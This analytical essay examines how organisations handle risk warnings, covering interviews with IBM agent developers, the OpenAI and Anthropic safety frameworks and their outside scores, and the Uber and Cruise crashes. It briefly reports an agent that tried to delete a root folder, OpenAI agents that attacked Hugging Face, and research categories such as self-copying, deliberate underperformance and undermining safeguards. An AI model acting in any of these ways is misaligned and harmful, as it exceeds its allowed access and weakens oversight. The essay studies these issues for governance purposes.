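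Inaccuracy was the most common worry. Nineteen of the 35 raised it, because a small error early in a long task can spoil every later step. Sixteen mentioned actions that nobody could explain or trace, and 14 mentioned leaks of personal information or intellectual property. Ten feared that an agent would expose or damage the systems it was connected to. In one case, a cybersecurity team had flagged an agent for trying to find and delete a root folder, the top-level directory that contains a system's other files.

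| Effect | Reason | Developers, out of 35 |
|---|---|---|
| Raised a risk's ranking | It would make the agent do its task badly | 14 |
| Raised a risk's ranking | Users might stop trusting or using the agent | 13 |
| Raised a risk's ranking | It could cause severe failures once the agent was in use | 12 |
| Raised a risk's ranking | It could break a law or regulation | 11 |
| Held back mitigation | Controls meant more engineering work | 22 |
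| Held back mitigation | The risk lay in another team's component or outside the developer's job | 15 |
| Held back mitigation | Controls would make the agent less capable | 12 |
| Held back mitigation | Other business priorities competed with it | 10 |
| Held back mitigation | There was too little time | 9 |

Developers mostly ranked a risk highly for reasons related to the product's success. One gave a high rank to the risk of exposing personal data to outside tools because clients always worried about it. Another gave a low rank to the risk that an agent would exploit users' trust because that issue came much later on the product's road map.

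Developers sometimes ranked a risk higher because nobody fully understood how to prevent it, as one did with leaks of proprietary data, and lower because the fix looked easy. A high ranking therefore did not mean that the team had the risk under control. Developers seemed most likely to act when a risk threatened the product, a workable control existed that did not make the agent much less useful, and their own team owned the part that needed changing.

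The developers' controls often restricted the agent. Fifteen developers had limited its freedom to improvise, for example by making it follow a fixed workflow, and seven required a person to approve or revise its actions. Fourteen added checks on its work, often using another model. Seventeen raised, in some form, the problem that a control built on a language model can be as unpredictable as the agent it checks.

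Unclear ownership had practical effects. One developer's agent relied on a tool with a security flaw. The team that owned the tool did not consider the flaw a priority, so the developer's team had to find a way around it. Another developer said he was the "tech guy" and that regulation was not really his concern. A third worked on a system that combined agents from several teams, and could not easily say who was responsible when an action failed.

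Lee and colleagues conclude that developers paid less attention to wider harms, such as job losses and threats to users' privacy, because there were few ways for a harm beyond any one product to come up. This is close to saying directly that routines shape which risks developers notice. The interviews give it some support, but the researchers asked which risks mattered for each person's own product, so a developer who worried about unemployment might reasonably have left it out. On privacy, 14 developers did worry about leaks, though mostly of company files and customer data, which clients would notice losing.

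Technical difficulty mattered as well. Ten developers struggled to assess the risks of their agents, and 13 said mature controls did not yet exist. Nine said they had no established guidance, and one of them said there were no resources at all. IBM had an AI Ethics Board and governance software, but Lee and colleagues did not assess how well these covered agents. It is therefore unclear whether the guidance was missing or had not reached the developers.

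### When team structure is a cause and when it records a priority

Many interviewees blamed incentives or their own lack of authority. Morgan, a former ethics worker at a large company, told Ali and colleagues that sometimes no vice-president would support the team if that meant getting in the way of a launch. Krasner's objection to Allison also applies here, because such a company's structure may simply put its leaders' priorities into practice.

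An invented example shows how to tell the difference. One team maintains a tool that another team's agent uses. A flaw in the tool would take five working days to fix. If nobody fixes it, the tool's owners will lose one day and the agent's developers twelve. The owners leave the flaw at the bottom of their list, although fixing it would save the company eight days overall. The boundary between the teams is a cause here, because a manager in charge of both would probably have the flaw fixed without caring any more about safety.

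Now suppose the company loses only three days in total to the flaw, and most of the damage falls on people who have never dealt with the company. A manager in charge of both teams would still have no business reason to spend five days on it. Merging the teams would not change the outcome, so the company's priorities explain it.

The IBM developer with the faulty tool may have been in the first situation, though Lee and colleagues do not report how much trouble the flaw caused either team. The ethics assessment that went to the wrong employee is a clearer case, because changing who filled it in would have taken almost no effort.

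The weakness of ethics staff seems to reflect a decision about priorities. Most interviewees in the study by Ali and colleagues either described no formal ethics process or contrasted ethics with the checks for privacy and security. Companies with those checks knew how to make a review matter, so the lack of one for ethics was probably not an oversight. Outside pressure may explain much of the difference. The IBM developers cited the European Union's data protection law and its AI Act as reasons to prioritise a risk, and Martelaro's interviewees associated formal hazard analysis with regulated industries.

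Executives can also override the usual arrangements. One participant in the Widder and Nafus study learned from an announcement that his company's leaders had cancelled two of his team's large contracts over ethical concerns. He agreed with the decision but regretted having no part in it. Another, whose employer had dropped a customer after widely reported misconduct, attributed such choices to the effect of public opinion on profit. These cases suggest that executives had the authority to act, even where staff below them had no regular way to ask them to.

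A structure that began as a decision about priorities can later have effects of its own. Suppose a chief executive deliberately keeps the ethics team small and away from launches. Five years later, a new product manager fails to consult the team because she has never heard of it, not because she is weighing ethics against revenue. Adding the team's name to the launch form may achieve more than telling her to care more about fairness.

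Interviews at a single point in time cannot show how often this happens. Companies reorganise frequently, and sometimes move a team for reasons unrelated to ethics. A researcher with access could compare the concerns the team raised before and after the move, and the changes that followed those concerns. Internal records would be better evidence for this than memories, as the documents on Facebook's integrity teams suggest.

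### Who agreed to talk

Researchers have trouble getting interviews with staff at these companies. Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people to obtain 25 interviews. Many refused because of non-disclosure agreements or advice from company lawyers, and four participants would not allow a recording. Martelaro and colleagues approached 37 people, many through personal connections, and interviewed eight. Two asked to see the questions in advance to make sure they had approval to answer.

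The job titles used to recruit interviewees also affect whose work a study covers. *Minimum Viable Ethics* (2024), an interview study of AI ethics professionals, recruited partly by searching LinkedIn for headings such as "AI ethics" and "responsible AI". It did not seek out legal or policy teams. This kind of search finds people whose companies give them such titles, but may miss a security engineer who stops more harmful launches than anyone with "ethics" in their title.

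| Study | Interviews | Where participants worked | Who they were |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metcalf and colleagues | 17 | Companies with over 1,000 staff and a large presence in California | People with ethics roles or a personal commitment to the subject |
| Widder and Nafus | 27 | Eight companies, three universities and six open-source projects | Mostly AI engineers and researchers |
| Martelaro and colleagues | 8 | Industry, consulting and a university | People whose work involved possible harms from AI |
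| Ali and colleagues | 25 | Mostly technology and consulting firms | Mostly current or former ethics workers |
| *Minimum Viable Ethics* | 26 | Eight US technology companies | AI ethics professionals |
| Lee and colleagues | 35 | IBM | Developers who had already dealt with agent risks |

Relying on volunteers can distort interview findings considerably. Suppose that 60 of 100 ethics workers feel ignored and 40 feel listened to. If a quarter of the ignored workers agree to an interview but only a tenth of the others do, the researcher meets 15 people who feel ignored and four who feel listened to. The proportion who feel ignored is then 79 per cent in the sample, compared with 60 per cent among all the workers. The bias could also run the other way, because the people with the worst stories may have signed the strictest confidentiality agreements or have the most to lose by talking.

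An internal IBM committee approved the study on condition that the researchers did not collect details such as age or gender. The three people who coded the interviews were IBM employees at the time, although they developed the themes in discussion with colleagues from outside the company. Developers may have been reluctant to criticise their employer in these circumstances. The participants had experience of reducing risks. This makes the gaps in what they mentioned more significant, since the average developer probably thinks about such risks less.

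People's explanations of their own inaction are also imperfect evidence, because "I had no authority" and "it wasn't my job" sound better than "I didn't think it mattered". More importantly, interviewees can describe harms they saw and failed to get fixed, but not harms they never noticed. Interviews will therefore tend to reveal warnings lost through lack of authority or money, and to miss harms for which the company had no category or test. The frequent complaints about incentives are good evidence that incentives matter, but they reveal little about how many risks routines prevent staff from noticing. For the same reason, interviews alone could hardly disprove the explanation based on routines.

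None of these studies set out to describe the red teams and evaluation groups at companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. The technology and consulting firms in the study by Ali and colleagues had roughly 6,000 or more employees, far more than either company had when the interviews took place. The IBM study is recent, but its participants were building products on top of AI models. Ethics staff at large software companies often have no formal role in launch decisions, whereas some AI developers' safety policies give their staff one on paper. The findings about lack of authority may therefore apply less directly to those developers, but confirming this would require interviews with their evaluators.

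## Published safety frameworks: which risks get a test, a threshold and a responsible team

Developers that give their safety staff a formal role usually do so in a *safety framework*, a published policy that sets out which severe risks they test for, at what level they must act, and what they will then do. Anthropic published the first one in September 2023. By December 2025 there were twelve, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities.

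### From a worry to a decision: biological weapons at OpenAI

Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) has three *tracked categories*, the areas OpenAI watches most closely: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement.

Work on a tracked category starts with a *threat model*, an account of who might cause a severe harm and how. For example, OpenAI considers a novice with a basic technical background who wants to make a known biological weapon. The Safety Advisory Group reviews and approves the threat model, and OpenAI sets capability thresholds to match it. An AI model reaches the High threshold if it gives the novice meaningful help beyond what 2021 tools could offer. It reaches Critical if it could help an expert create a highly dangerous new biological agent, or could carry out the whole production process itself once connected to laboratory equipment.

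The fixed year matters because each increase in risk might look small if OpenAI compared each model with the best one already available. NASA's reviewers made a similar comparison when they judged new O-ring damage against the damage they had accepted last time.

Specialists then write tests for five stages of making a weapon, from the first idea to its release, including how to fix laboratory procedures that go wrong. Testers use a version of the model that hardly ever refuses, because a determined attacker might get round the refusals. They run automated tests first, each with a preset score that suggests the model may have reached a threshold. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group in a *Capabilities Report*. The group can decide whether the model has crossed the threshold or ask for a "deep dive", such as a study in a real laboratory. If the model reaches none of the preset scores,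 the group may stop without a deep dive.

A model at the High level needs safeguards before OpenAI releases it. The company can train the model to refuse harmful requests, monitor users for suspicious ones, or limit access to people it trusts, and it must also tighten security around the weights. Staff describe these measures and how well they work in a second document, the *Safeguards Report*. The advisory group then makes its recommendation but cannot block a launch. OpenAI's leaders appoint the group's members and can decide without the group, although the board can reverse their decision.

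A tester who sees an alarming answer about growing bacteria can therefore put it in a report that a group has to read. However, OpenAI prioritises biological tests because it considers those threats potentially more severe, and it also uses the results as indicators for chemical weapons, so a model that was unusually good at chemistry but ordinary at biology might not reach the threshold.

### A harm without a threshold

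Emotional dependence on a chatbot has no such combination of test, threshold and responsible team. Neither OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* nor its *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026 lists it as a category. The newer document covers "harmful manipulation", but its examples are influence operations and election interference, not lonely users who stop seeing friends.

| Step | Biological weapons | Emotional dependence |
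|---|---|---|
| Category | Tracked | None |
| Threat model | Approved by the Safety Advisory Group | None in either framework |
| Threshold | High and Critical | None |
| Evaluation | Automated tests, then expert studies if needed | Handled outside the frameworks |
| Safeguards | Required before release at the High level | Left to other policies |
| Approval | Advisory group recommends, leadership decides | No separate step in either framework |

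OpenAI's 2025 framework mentions continuing research on models' "relational capabilities", including their effect on emotional well-being. In October 2025 the company announced that it would add emotional reliance to its standard safety tests for new models, but it has not published a threshold at which a bad result would require action. The framework also has no threshold for sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter and agree with its user.

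The reason lies partly in OpenAI's five criteria for a tracked category. There must be a plausible route from the AI capability to the harm, and OpenAI must be able to test for the capability. The harm must be severe, meaning death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It must be new, meaning people could not have caused it in the same way with the tools of 2021. Finally, it must be "instantaneous or irremediable", meaning the damage is immediate or cannot feasibly be put right.

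Suppose a chatbot has 400 million users, and each year one in 100,000 becomes so dependent on it that they suffer grave harm. That makes 4,000 people, enough to count as severe. But the harm builds up slowly and the company could retrain the model, so this risk would probably fail the last criterion. It would fit the 2026 document even less well, because the severity level there is more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident, and these would be 4,000 separate incidents.

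The reasoning behind the last criterion is sensible. A company can correct a slow harm after it appears, but it may be too late once an epidemic has begun. This argument depends on someone watching for the slow harm and having enough influence to get it corrected.

### How a category joins or leaves the list

OpenAI reviews its tracked categories periodically or when it learns something significant, and reconsiders the whole framework at least once a year. The Safety Advisory Group recommends changes and the company's leaders decide on them, so the people who approve launches also decide which risks can hold one up.

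In its 2025 revision, OpenAI split its old category of "model autonomy" into parts. It kept AI self-improvement on the tracked list and moved long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction, to a new list of *research categories*. These are abilities that could contribute to severe harm but do not yet meet the criteria for tracking. The list also includes a model's ability to copy itself and survive on its own, to underperform deliberately in tests, and to undermine its safeguards. OpenAI commits to developing threat models and better tests for each ability on the list.

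OpenAI also moved nuclear weapons to the research list, although hardly anyone doubts that they are a severe risk. It explained that it could not fully study the risk without classified information, and that fissile material is hard to get. A risk that is hard to measure gets a less demanding procedure, which in turn produces fewer results for managers to look at. OpenAI has tried to guard against this by promising to invest in measurement, but it has not set a deadline.

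OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework altogether. It argued that many of the problems needed solutions from society as a whole, and that the risk did not fit its definition of severe harm. It kept its ban on using its products for political manipulation and continued to investigate influence operations. OpenAI may also have had a commercial reason. Fortune reported that the company had previously said it would not release a model presenting more than a "medium" risk, so a high score for persuasion could have stopped a launch. The published reasoning does not show whether that mattered to anyone at the company.

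A year later, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* restored manipulation as a risk category. Its four categories match those in the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which is strong evidence that outside rules can put a risk on a company's list after its own criteria have removed it. The framework gives three numbered tiers of capability for each of cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, but for manipulation it has only a paragraph calling OpenAI's approach exploratory. OpenAI believes that monitoring after release may deal with manipulation better than tests beforehand, which is plausible for influence operations, since they may be visible only in the coordinated behaviour of many accounts. But the Code, as METR quotes it, requires measurable tiers for every systemic risk a company identifies. The published document is a summary, so the full version may contain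 more.

OpenAI's first framework, from 2023, made the search for unknown risks one of its main elements. The 2025 version replaced that search with a general risk assessment that draws on internal research and outside advice. OpenAI also gave less priority to safety drills, preferring continuous attempts to break its safeguards. Those attempts may well find more faults in the safeguards, but drills test whether staff know whom to call.

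### Is a short list a reasonable choice?

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, defends the narrow scope of these frameworks. It says a risk must have four features to belong in one: the AI model makes the danger worse than existing tools do, the harm would be very large, there is a credible way for it to happen, and it would be sudden or irreversible. The Forum adds that governments broadly agree on such dangers, while views of other AI risks may vary between cultures. Most companies have separate policies for ordinary harms.

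There is a good practical argument for limiting a framework to a few risks. A hypothetical team with 1,200 working days a year could spend 400 on each of three risks or 40 on each of thirty, and 40 days might not be enough to plan one laboratory study. Clear categories also have supporters outside the industry. When OpenAI revised its framework in 2025, Fortune reported that some safety experts praised the clearer list of risks and the attention to models that copy themselves or evade safeguards.

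Critics answer that risks left off the list get neglected. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected that OpenAI had downgraded or excluded key risks, and warned that OpenAI's own list of changes was incomplete. He noted that other companies shared several of the faults he found.

Readers can use METR's summary of the threats in each policy to count the risks that companies name. The summary dates from December 2025, before Anthropic rewrote its policy.

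| Risk named in the policy | Companies, out of 12 |
|---|---|
| Biological or chemical weapons | 11 |
| Cyberattacks or malware | 11 |
| Automated AI research | 6 |
| Loss of control, misalignment or advanced autonomy | 5 |
| Manipulation or persuasion | 2 |
| Unlawful discrimination | 2 |
| Emotional dependence | 0 |

The companies did not draw up their lists independently, so agreement between eleven of them is weaker support for the top two rows than it appears. OpenAI acknowledges in footnotes that Meta's framework helped inform its five criteria and that its two reports parallel Anthropic's. Metcalf and colleagues' "blinkered isomorphism" would produce the same table, but so would twelve groups of experts who each concluded that biological weapons were the worst danger. Some copying would also do no harm if the first company had chosen well.

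A company can also name a risk without committing to a threshold for it or to conditions for halting development. METR found thresholds for dangerous capabilities in nine of the twelve policies and conditions for halting development in eight.

Scarce resources are a better reason to test only a short list of risks than to watch for only those risks. No company could afford a full evaluation of every harm, but it takes little effort to keep a second list of harms that nobody tests yet and have one person read reports about them. OpenAI's research categories are a list of this kind for five severe risks. Scarce resources don't explain why a company could not publish a similar list for slower harms. The Forum describes two ways to look for new dangers, studying how people use released models and consulting experts in other fields, but it says only that "some developers" do this.

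The Forum also discusses a weakness in how companies decide that a risk is acceptable. A developer can compare its model with a fixed point in the past or with what rivals have already released. The second method adapts to events but may allow what the Forum calls "risk creep". OpenAI uses a fixed year for its biological threshold, but it can also relax its safeguards in response to a rival's release. It can do so only if it confirms the facts, judges that overall risk would not rise meaningfully, announces the change, and stays more protective than the rival. Two companies that both kept this last condition could not keep lowering their safeguards in response to each other, but a third company with no safeguards could still lead both to reduce theirs almost to nothing.

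### What Anthropic and OpenAI changed in 2026

Until February 2026, Anthropic's policy worked rather like OpenAI's. A *capability threshold* determined when the company had to improve its protections, and *required safeguards* set the standard those protections had to meet. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) put much more weight on a *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, where the company sets goals for its safety work, and on *Risk Reports*, where it assesses the dangers of its models. The policy opens with industry-wide recommendations and has an appendix on commitments that relate to competitors.

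The most disputed change was to the promise to pause. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that Anthropic had dropped its pledge to stop development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and would now pause only if it had a significant lead over its rivals. This is very direct evidence for the commercial explanation, since the company itself tied its caution to the state of competition. Anthropic might reply that a pause by one company does little good if less careful ones overtake it.

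GovAI, a research centre for AI governance, cautiously supported the new policy in its assessment, *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. It thought being honest about constraints was better than keeping commitments that the company would not follow. It added that the overall effect would depend on how Anthropic implemented the policy and how other companies reacted.

An outsider can check a fixed threshold more easily than a long report, because the company has either met it or not. A report can cover dangers that have no threshold yet, but it relies more on judgement, so its value depends heavily on who reads it. In April 2026 Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body separate from management, the power to request outside review of Risk Reports and to approve the choice of reviewers. The trust must also receive regular briefings. This creates a new way to escalate concerns to people who are not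 responsible for sales.

The Roadmap has already led to some work. In the same month, Anthropic recorded that it had launched ambitious research projects and finished an internal report on how different data retention practices could improve its safeguards. After meeting its goal of launching the projects, it set more detailed goals for them. By July the policy had reached version 3.4, after four changes of version number in 134 days. Frequent revision suggests that somebody is paying attention, but it makes it harder for outsiders to know which promise applied on a given day.

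On 7 August, a few weeks after its agents had attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, an unreleased model. It had rated earlier models no higher than High. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that the company quickly responded by extending its monitoring to every use of Astra with tools, not just training and evaluation. It estimated that monitoring took about 20 per cent as much computing power as the work being monitored.

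A category that OpenAI had defined well in advance thus led to expensive precautions within days, as supporters of frameworks hope. It is hard to say how much the category contributed, because OpenAI might have tightened its controls after the attack on Hugging Face anyway.

The same episode tested the framework's wording. If a model reaches the Critical level, OpenAI must halt its development until the company has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. In August OpenAI paused a significant number of jobs but let some Astra training continue under stricter controls. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed on 1 September that the model met the Critical threshold. Whether the company followed its rule depends on when it had "specified" adequate safeguards, and OpenAI itself decides that. In 2025 it had written that it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical.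 According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), it was still rewriting the document two weeks before it confirmed Astra's level.

The 2025 framework concentrates on deployment and covers models at earlier stages mainly when forecasts suggest a severe risk. In August 2026 OpenAI wrote that it needed a broader approach, with stronger evidence of good behaviour throughout training. By November it required a safety review before a model moved from research to use by employees, and another before public release. It had also introduced *safety cases*, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe enough. OpenAI does not appear to have published a third version of the framework by then.

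These changes support the claim about routines, since OpenAI decided that its main procedure covered too few stages of a model's life. The changes look more like learning than drift under the test that Barkett and colleagues propose, but Anthropic's new condition on pausing is harder to classify.

### How outside assessors score the frameworks

The most detailed assessment is *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, by researchers at SaferAI. They scored twelve frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came first with 34 per cent and Cohere last with 8, and the median was 18. A company that adopted the best practice found in any of the twelve frameworks for each criterion would score 54 per cent.

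| Part of the framework | Median score | Score using the best practices of all twelve |
|---|---|---|
| Risk governance | 20% | 75% |
| Risk treatment | 21% | 54% |
| Risk identification | 16% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | 39% |

Nobody yet knows how to estimate some AI risks well, so technical difficulty may explain why even the best practices reach only 39 per cent on analysis. It does not explain the low median for governance, because a company needs no scientific breakthrough to appoint a senior risk officer or have an internal auditor check that staff follow the policy. Yet the median score for having an executive risk officer was zero, and only Anthropic described such a post in detail. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit.

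Those two gaps concern reporting to management. An evaluator can go to a risk officer who is not running the launch, and an auditor can check whether warnings reached the right people. Most of the companies also scored close to zero for commitments to look for unknown risks. All twelve scored below 25 per cent for defining how much risk they would tolerate, often because they used words such as "acceptable" without saying what would count as acceptable. OpenAI's threshold for biological help is fairly concrete by comparison, but it judges safeguards by whether they "sufficiently minimize" the danger.

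The low scores should be interpreted with some care. One of the SaferAI researchers, Siméon Campos, also led the work that proposed the standard they applied, and companies may reasonably disagree with parts of it. The researchers point out that scoring involves judgement, and that they assessed whether a commitment was present, not how good it was.

In *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework Does Not Guarantee Any AI Risk Mitigation Practices* (2025), Sam Coggins and colleagues classified what the framework demands, encourages, allows or refuses, and compared its coverage with a large catalogue of AI risks. They found that the framework called for evaluation of only a small minority of those risks and left the chief executive free to deploy dangerous systems.

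The framework requires a model at the High level to have safeguards before release, but OpenAI's leaders decide whether those safeguards are good enough, and they can do so without the advisory group. The requirement therefore holds only as long as they apply it honestly, which makes the paper's title less of an overstatement than it first seems. This fits the explanation based on internal power, because the framework itself gives leaders this discretion, and they would have it even if every team followed its procedures perfectly.

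The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI, assesses companies more broadly in its *AI Safety Index*. According to the SaferAI researchers, the index covers 33 indicators in six areas, and many of the indicators fall outside the frameworks. The best overall grade in the two 2025 editions was a C+. The institute also sends companies a questionnaire about practices they have not published. The answers can reveal unpublished procedures, but they are still the company's own account, and a company with poor practices has good reason not to reply.

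Audits would provide better evidence than scores or questionnaires, because an auditor can compare the policy with records of what staff did. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues note in the Singapore consensus document that audits of organisations, rather than tests of their models, are still uncommon.

### What a framework leaves unknown, and what the law adds

OpenAI's list of changes to its framework gives a clear example of practice differing from a written rule. Until 2025 the framework rated risks as low, medium, high or critical. OpenAI then removed the two lowest levels because, it explained, they "were not operationally involved" in its work. By OpenAI's account, then, staff used only the top two levels of a scale that outsiders had been reading for more than a year.

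Job titles raise a similar problem. Under the governance framework of May 2026, the head of preparedness, among others, may propose changes to the framework. A reader with only that document would not have known about the August dispute, which Constantin described, over whether the preparedness team still existed.

Some of the missing evidence exists inside OpenAI, which has committed to documenting the reports that reach its Safety Advisory Group and the group's reasoning. Employees can ask for a summary of test results and recommendations. These records would show how often the group asked for a deep dive and how often leaders overruled the group. They might also include harms that someone mentioned but nobody could categorise, although a warning that was dropped at the first step would never have reached the group.

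California has made parts of these policies binding. Its Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) requires large developers to write, publish, implement and comply with a framework. The SaferAI researchers note that a company can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, but that it remains legally unclear what counts as a violation. The fines also give companies a reason to commit to less. Frameworks often use phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate", and commitments worded this way are very hard to violate.

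Developers of the most capable models can show that they comply with the EU's AI Act by signing the Code of Practice, which commits them to give regulators a framework that meets set criteria. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026).

SB 53 also regulates escalation. Large developers must regularly send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. They must also give staff who work on such risks an anonymous way to report a danger, update the person who reported it each month, and share the report with officers and directors at least once a quarter. A security tester whose manager has suppressed a warning therefore has another way to reach the company's leaders. However, the channel covers only catastrophic dangers and breaches of the act, so a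 colleague worried about emotional dependence would probably still have to persuade the manager.

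## Earlier investigations of technology firms: Uber, Cruise and Facebook

Unusually full records of how staff dealt with a danger have become public for three technology companies. In 2018 a test car belonging to the ride-hailing company Uber killed a pedestrian. In 2020 a movement that denied the result of the US presidential election grew rapidly on Facebook. In 2023 a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM), dragged a woman along a street in San Francisco.

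### Uber's test car

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had fitted with experimental self-driving software hit Elaine Herzberg at 39 miles per hour as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency, investigated. According to its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact.

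The software sorted objects into vehicles, pedestrians, bicycles and "other", and then predicted where each would go. It never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the neighbouring lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switched between vehicle and other | Switched between the two paths above |
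| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the neighbouring lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

Whenever the classification changed, the software discarded its record of her previous positions, so it could not tell that she was steadily crossing the road. Even if it had classified her correctly, it might not have predicted her path. Fortune (2019) quoted an earlier NTSB document as saying that the design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". The final report qualified this, saying that the software did not expect people to cross away from a crosswalk but could sometimes predict it from their movement if it kept classifying them as pedestrians.

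The software registered an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber's designers had built in a one-second delay because they worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. The delay gave the software time to check the hazard and the human operator time to take over, but the operator got no alert when it began. The design also allowed hard braking only if it would prevent a collision altogether, and by the end of the delay it was too late for that. The car sounded an alert and began to slow gently 0.2 seconds before it hit her.

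The operator had been streaming a television show on her phone and had spent nearly a third of the trip looking down. The NTSB named her inattention as the probable cause, and estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react. It also blamed the way Uber supervised its operators. A camera filmed them, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings, usually only after someone had reported a problem. Between April 2017 and February 2018 these checks caught 18 operators breaking the phone rule, of whom Uber retrained nine and dismissed nine. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had watched this operator's recordings before the crash, and Uber had rewarded her for her performance in late 2017.

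Regular checks would not have taken much time. Uber had 254 operators and 16 supervisors in Tempe, or about 16 operators per supervisor. Watching ten minutes of each operator's driving every week would have taken each supervisor less than three hours a week.

About five months before the crash, Uber had also cut the crew of each test car from two people to one. The second person had recorded unusual events on a laptop, and a new tablet made this simple enough for the driver to do. The change let Uber run more cars, but it removed someone who might have noticed a pedestrian or told the driver to put her phone away. Uber's self-driving unit employed more than 1,000 people but had no safety division, no formal safety plan and nobody whose sole job was to assess such risks. Its head of operations also served as safety manager but had no experience in safety management.

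Category was the first of the six steps from warning to response that failed at Uber. The company's software was not designed to account for jaywalkers, although the company knew about the hazard. Its trainers used motorised dummies to prepare operators for jaywalkers, operators told investigators that they met them routinely, and its cars had driven the route about 50,000 times. Measurement failed because hardly anyone watched the recordings, and authority was weak because the safety manager also ran operations. The response came too late, partly because of a deliberate design choice.

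Incentives explain Uber's decision to remove the second operator from its test cars at least as well as routine does, since the change let the same staff do more test driving. Incentives explain less well why the software did not account for jaywalkers. A self-driving car that cannot cope with jaywalkers is hard to sell, so Uber's leaders would presumably have wanted to know about the problem.

Technical difficulty was a factor too, because recognising objects is hard for any such system. But the NTSB criticised Uber for not expecting its software to fail and not providing more backup. The Volvo had its own automatic emergency brakes, but they were switched off whenever Uber's software was driving because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not rank competing commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's movements. The brakes prevented the collision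 in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 miles per hour in the other three, although the simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly.

When Uber resumed testing nine months after the crash, it had changed its radar frequency and worked with Volvo to settle which system's commands took priority. Its software now accounted for jaywalkers, kept an object's history when it reclassified the object, and no longer delayed braking. Each car carried two people again, and a new camera alerted the driver and a supervisor when the driver looked away for several seconds. Uber set up a safety department independent of the development teams, and any employee could ask for testing to stop.

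Uber's own simulation suggested that the new software would have braked in time to save Herzberg. The company also reported no increase in false alarms after it removed the delay. But it was testing at up to 25 miles per hour, down from 45 before the crash, so the designers' worry about false alarms may still have been justified at the higher speed.

### What Cruise knew and whom it told

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human-driven Nissan hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi. The taxi hit her and stopped. Cruise said in a statement that its software misclassified the collision as a side impact. The taxi then pulled forward and dragged her about 20 feet.

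Three weeks later, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permit and accused the company of failing to disclose the dragging. Cruise and GM hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to find out what Cruise had told officials. Cruise (2024) published the firm's report, which draws on more than 205,000 documents and interviews with 88 current or former staff and contractors.

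| Time on 3 October | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:14 a.m. | The full video of the crash becomes available, but nobody receives a notification |
| 2:23 a.m. | Photographs of the scene reach the incident database |
| 3:45 a.m. | A manager posts that the car may have moved with the pedestrian underneath |
| 6:25 a.m. | The chief operating officer messages six other senior leaders about it |
| 6:45 a.m. | Senior leaders discuss the dragging and leave the public statement unchanged |
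| 10:30 a.m. | Staff brief the federal road-safety regulator without mentioning the dragging |
| 1:40 p.m. | Cruise sends the regulator the full video |
| 2:37 p.m. | Cruise files a written report that leaves out the dragging |

Cruise staff could have found out sooner what had happened. A contractor at the scene had seen blood and skin two to three car lengths behind the taxi and taken photographs. Someone told him to bring his phone to the office instead of posting the pictures in the usual channel, and he believed this was to protect the woman's privacy. Cruise's system notified staff of the full video only after all the car's other data had uploaded, more than four hours after the video was ready.

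Even so, the news moved up the company quickly. The manager's post reached a 77-person channel, and within three hours the chief executive, Kyle Vogt, had a message about it. More than 100 employees knew of the dragging before the company met officials that day. Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024) reported that staff who briefed regulators had learned of it "on the fly". That roughly matches the account of the vice-president who briefed the mayor's office. She said she first noticed the car moving again as the video played. The manager who posted the 3:45 message was on the same call and did not bring it up.

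It does not fit the federal briefing. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) had asked in advance what the car did after the impact. In a preparatory meeting, Cruise's deputy general counsel called the movement the "biggest issue candidly". The team drafted an answer but decided to play the full video and wait for questions. The video kept cutting out because of a poor home internet connection, nobody asked about the dragging, and nobody at Cruise raised it.

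Quinn Emanuel attributes much of this to the company's early focus on the press. The first news reports blamed the taxi and did not mention the Nissan. Cruise had a 14-second video that showed the Nissan hitting the pedestrian first, and executives who felt "under siege" spent much of the night deciding how to use it. The emergency meeting was supposed to establish how the accident had happened, but it dealt almost entirely with correcting the news coverage. One executive proposed starting meetings with regulators by showing a short clip to "establish clear fault of human driver", though apparently nobody showed it.

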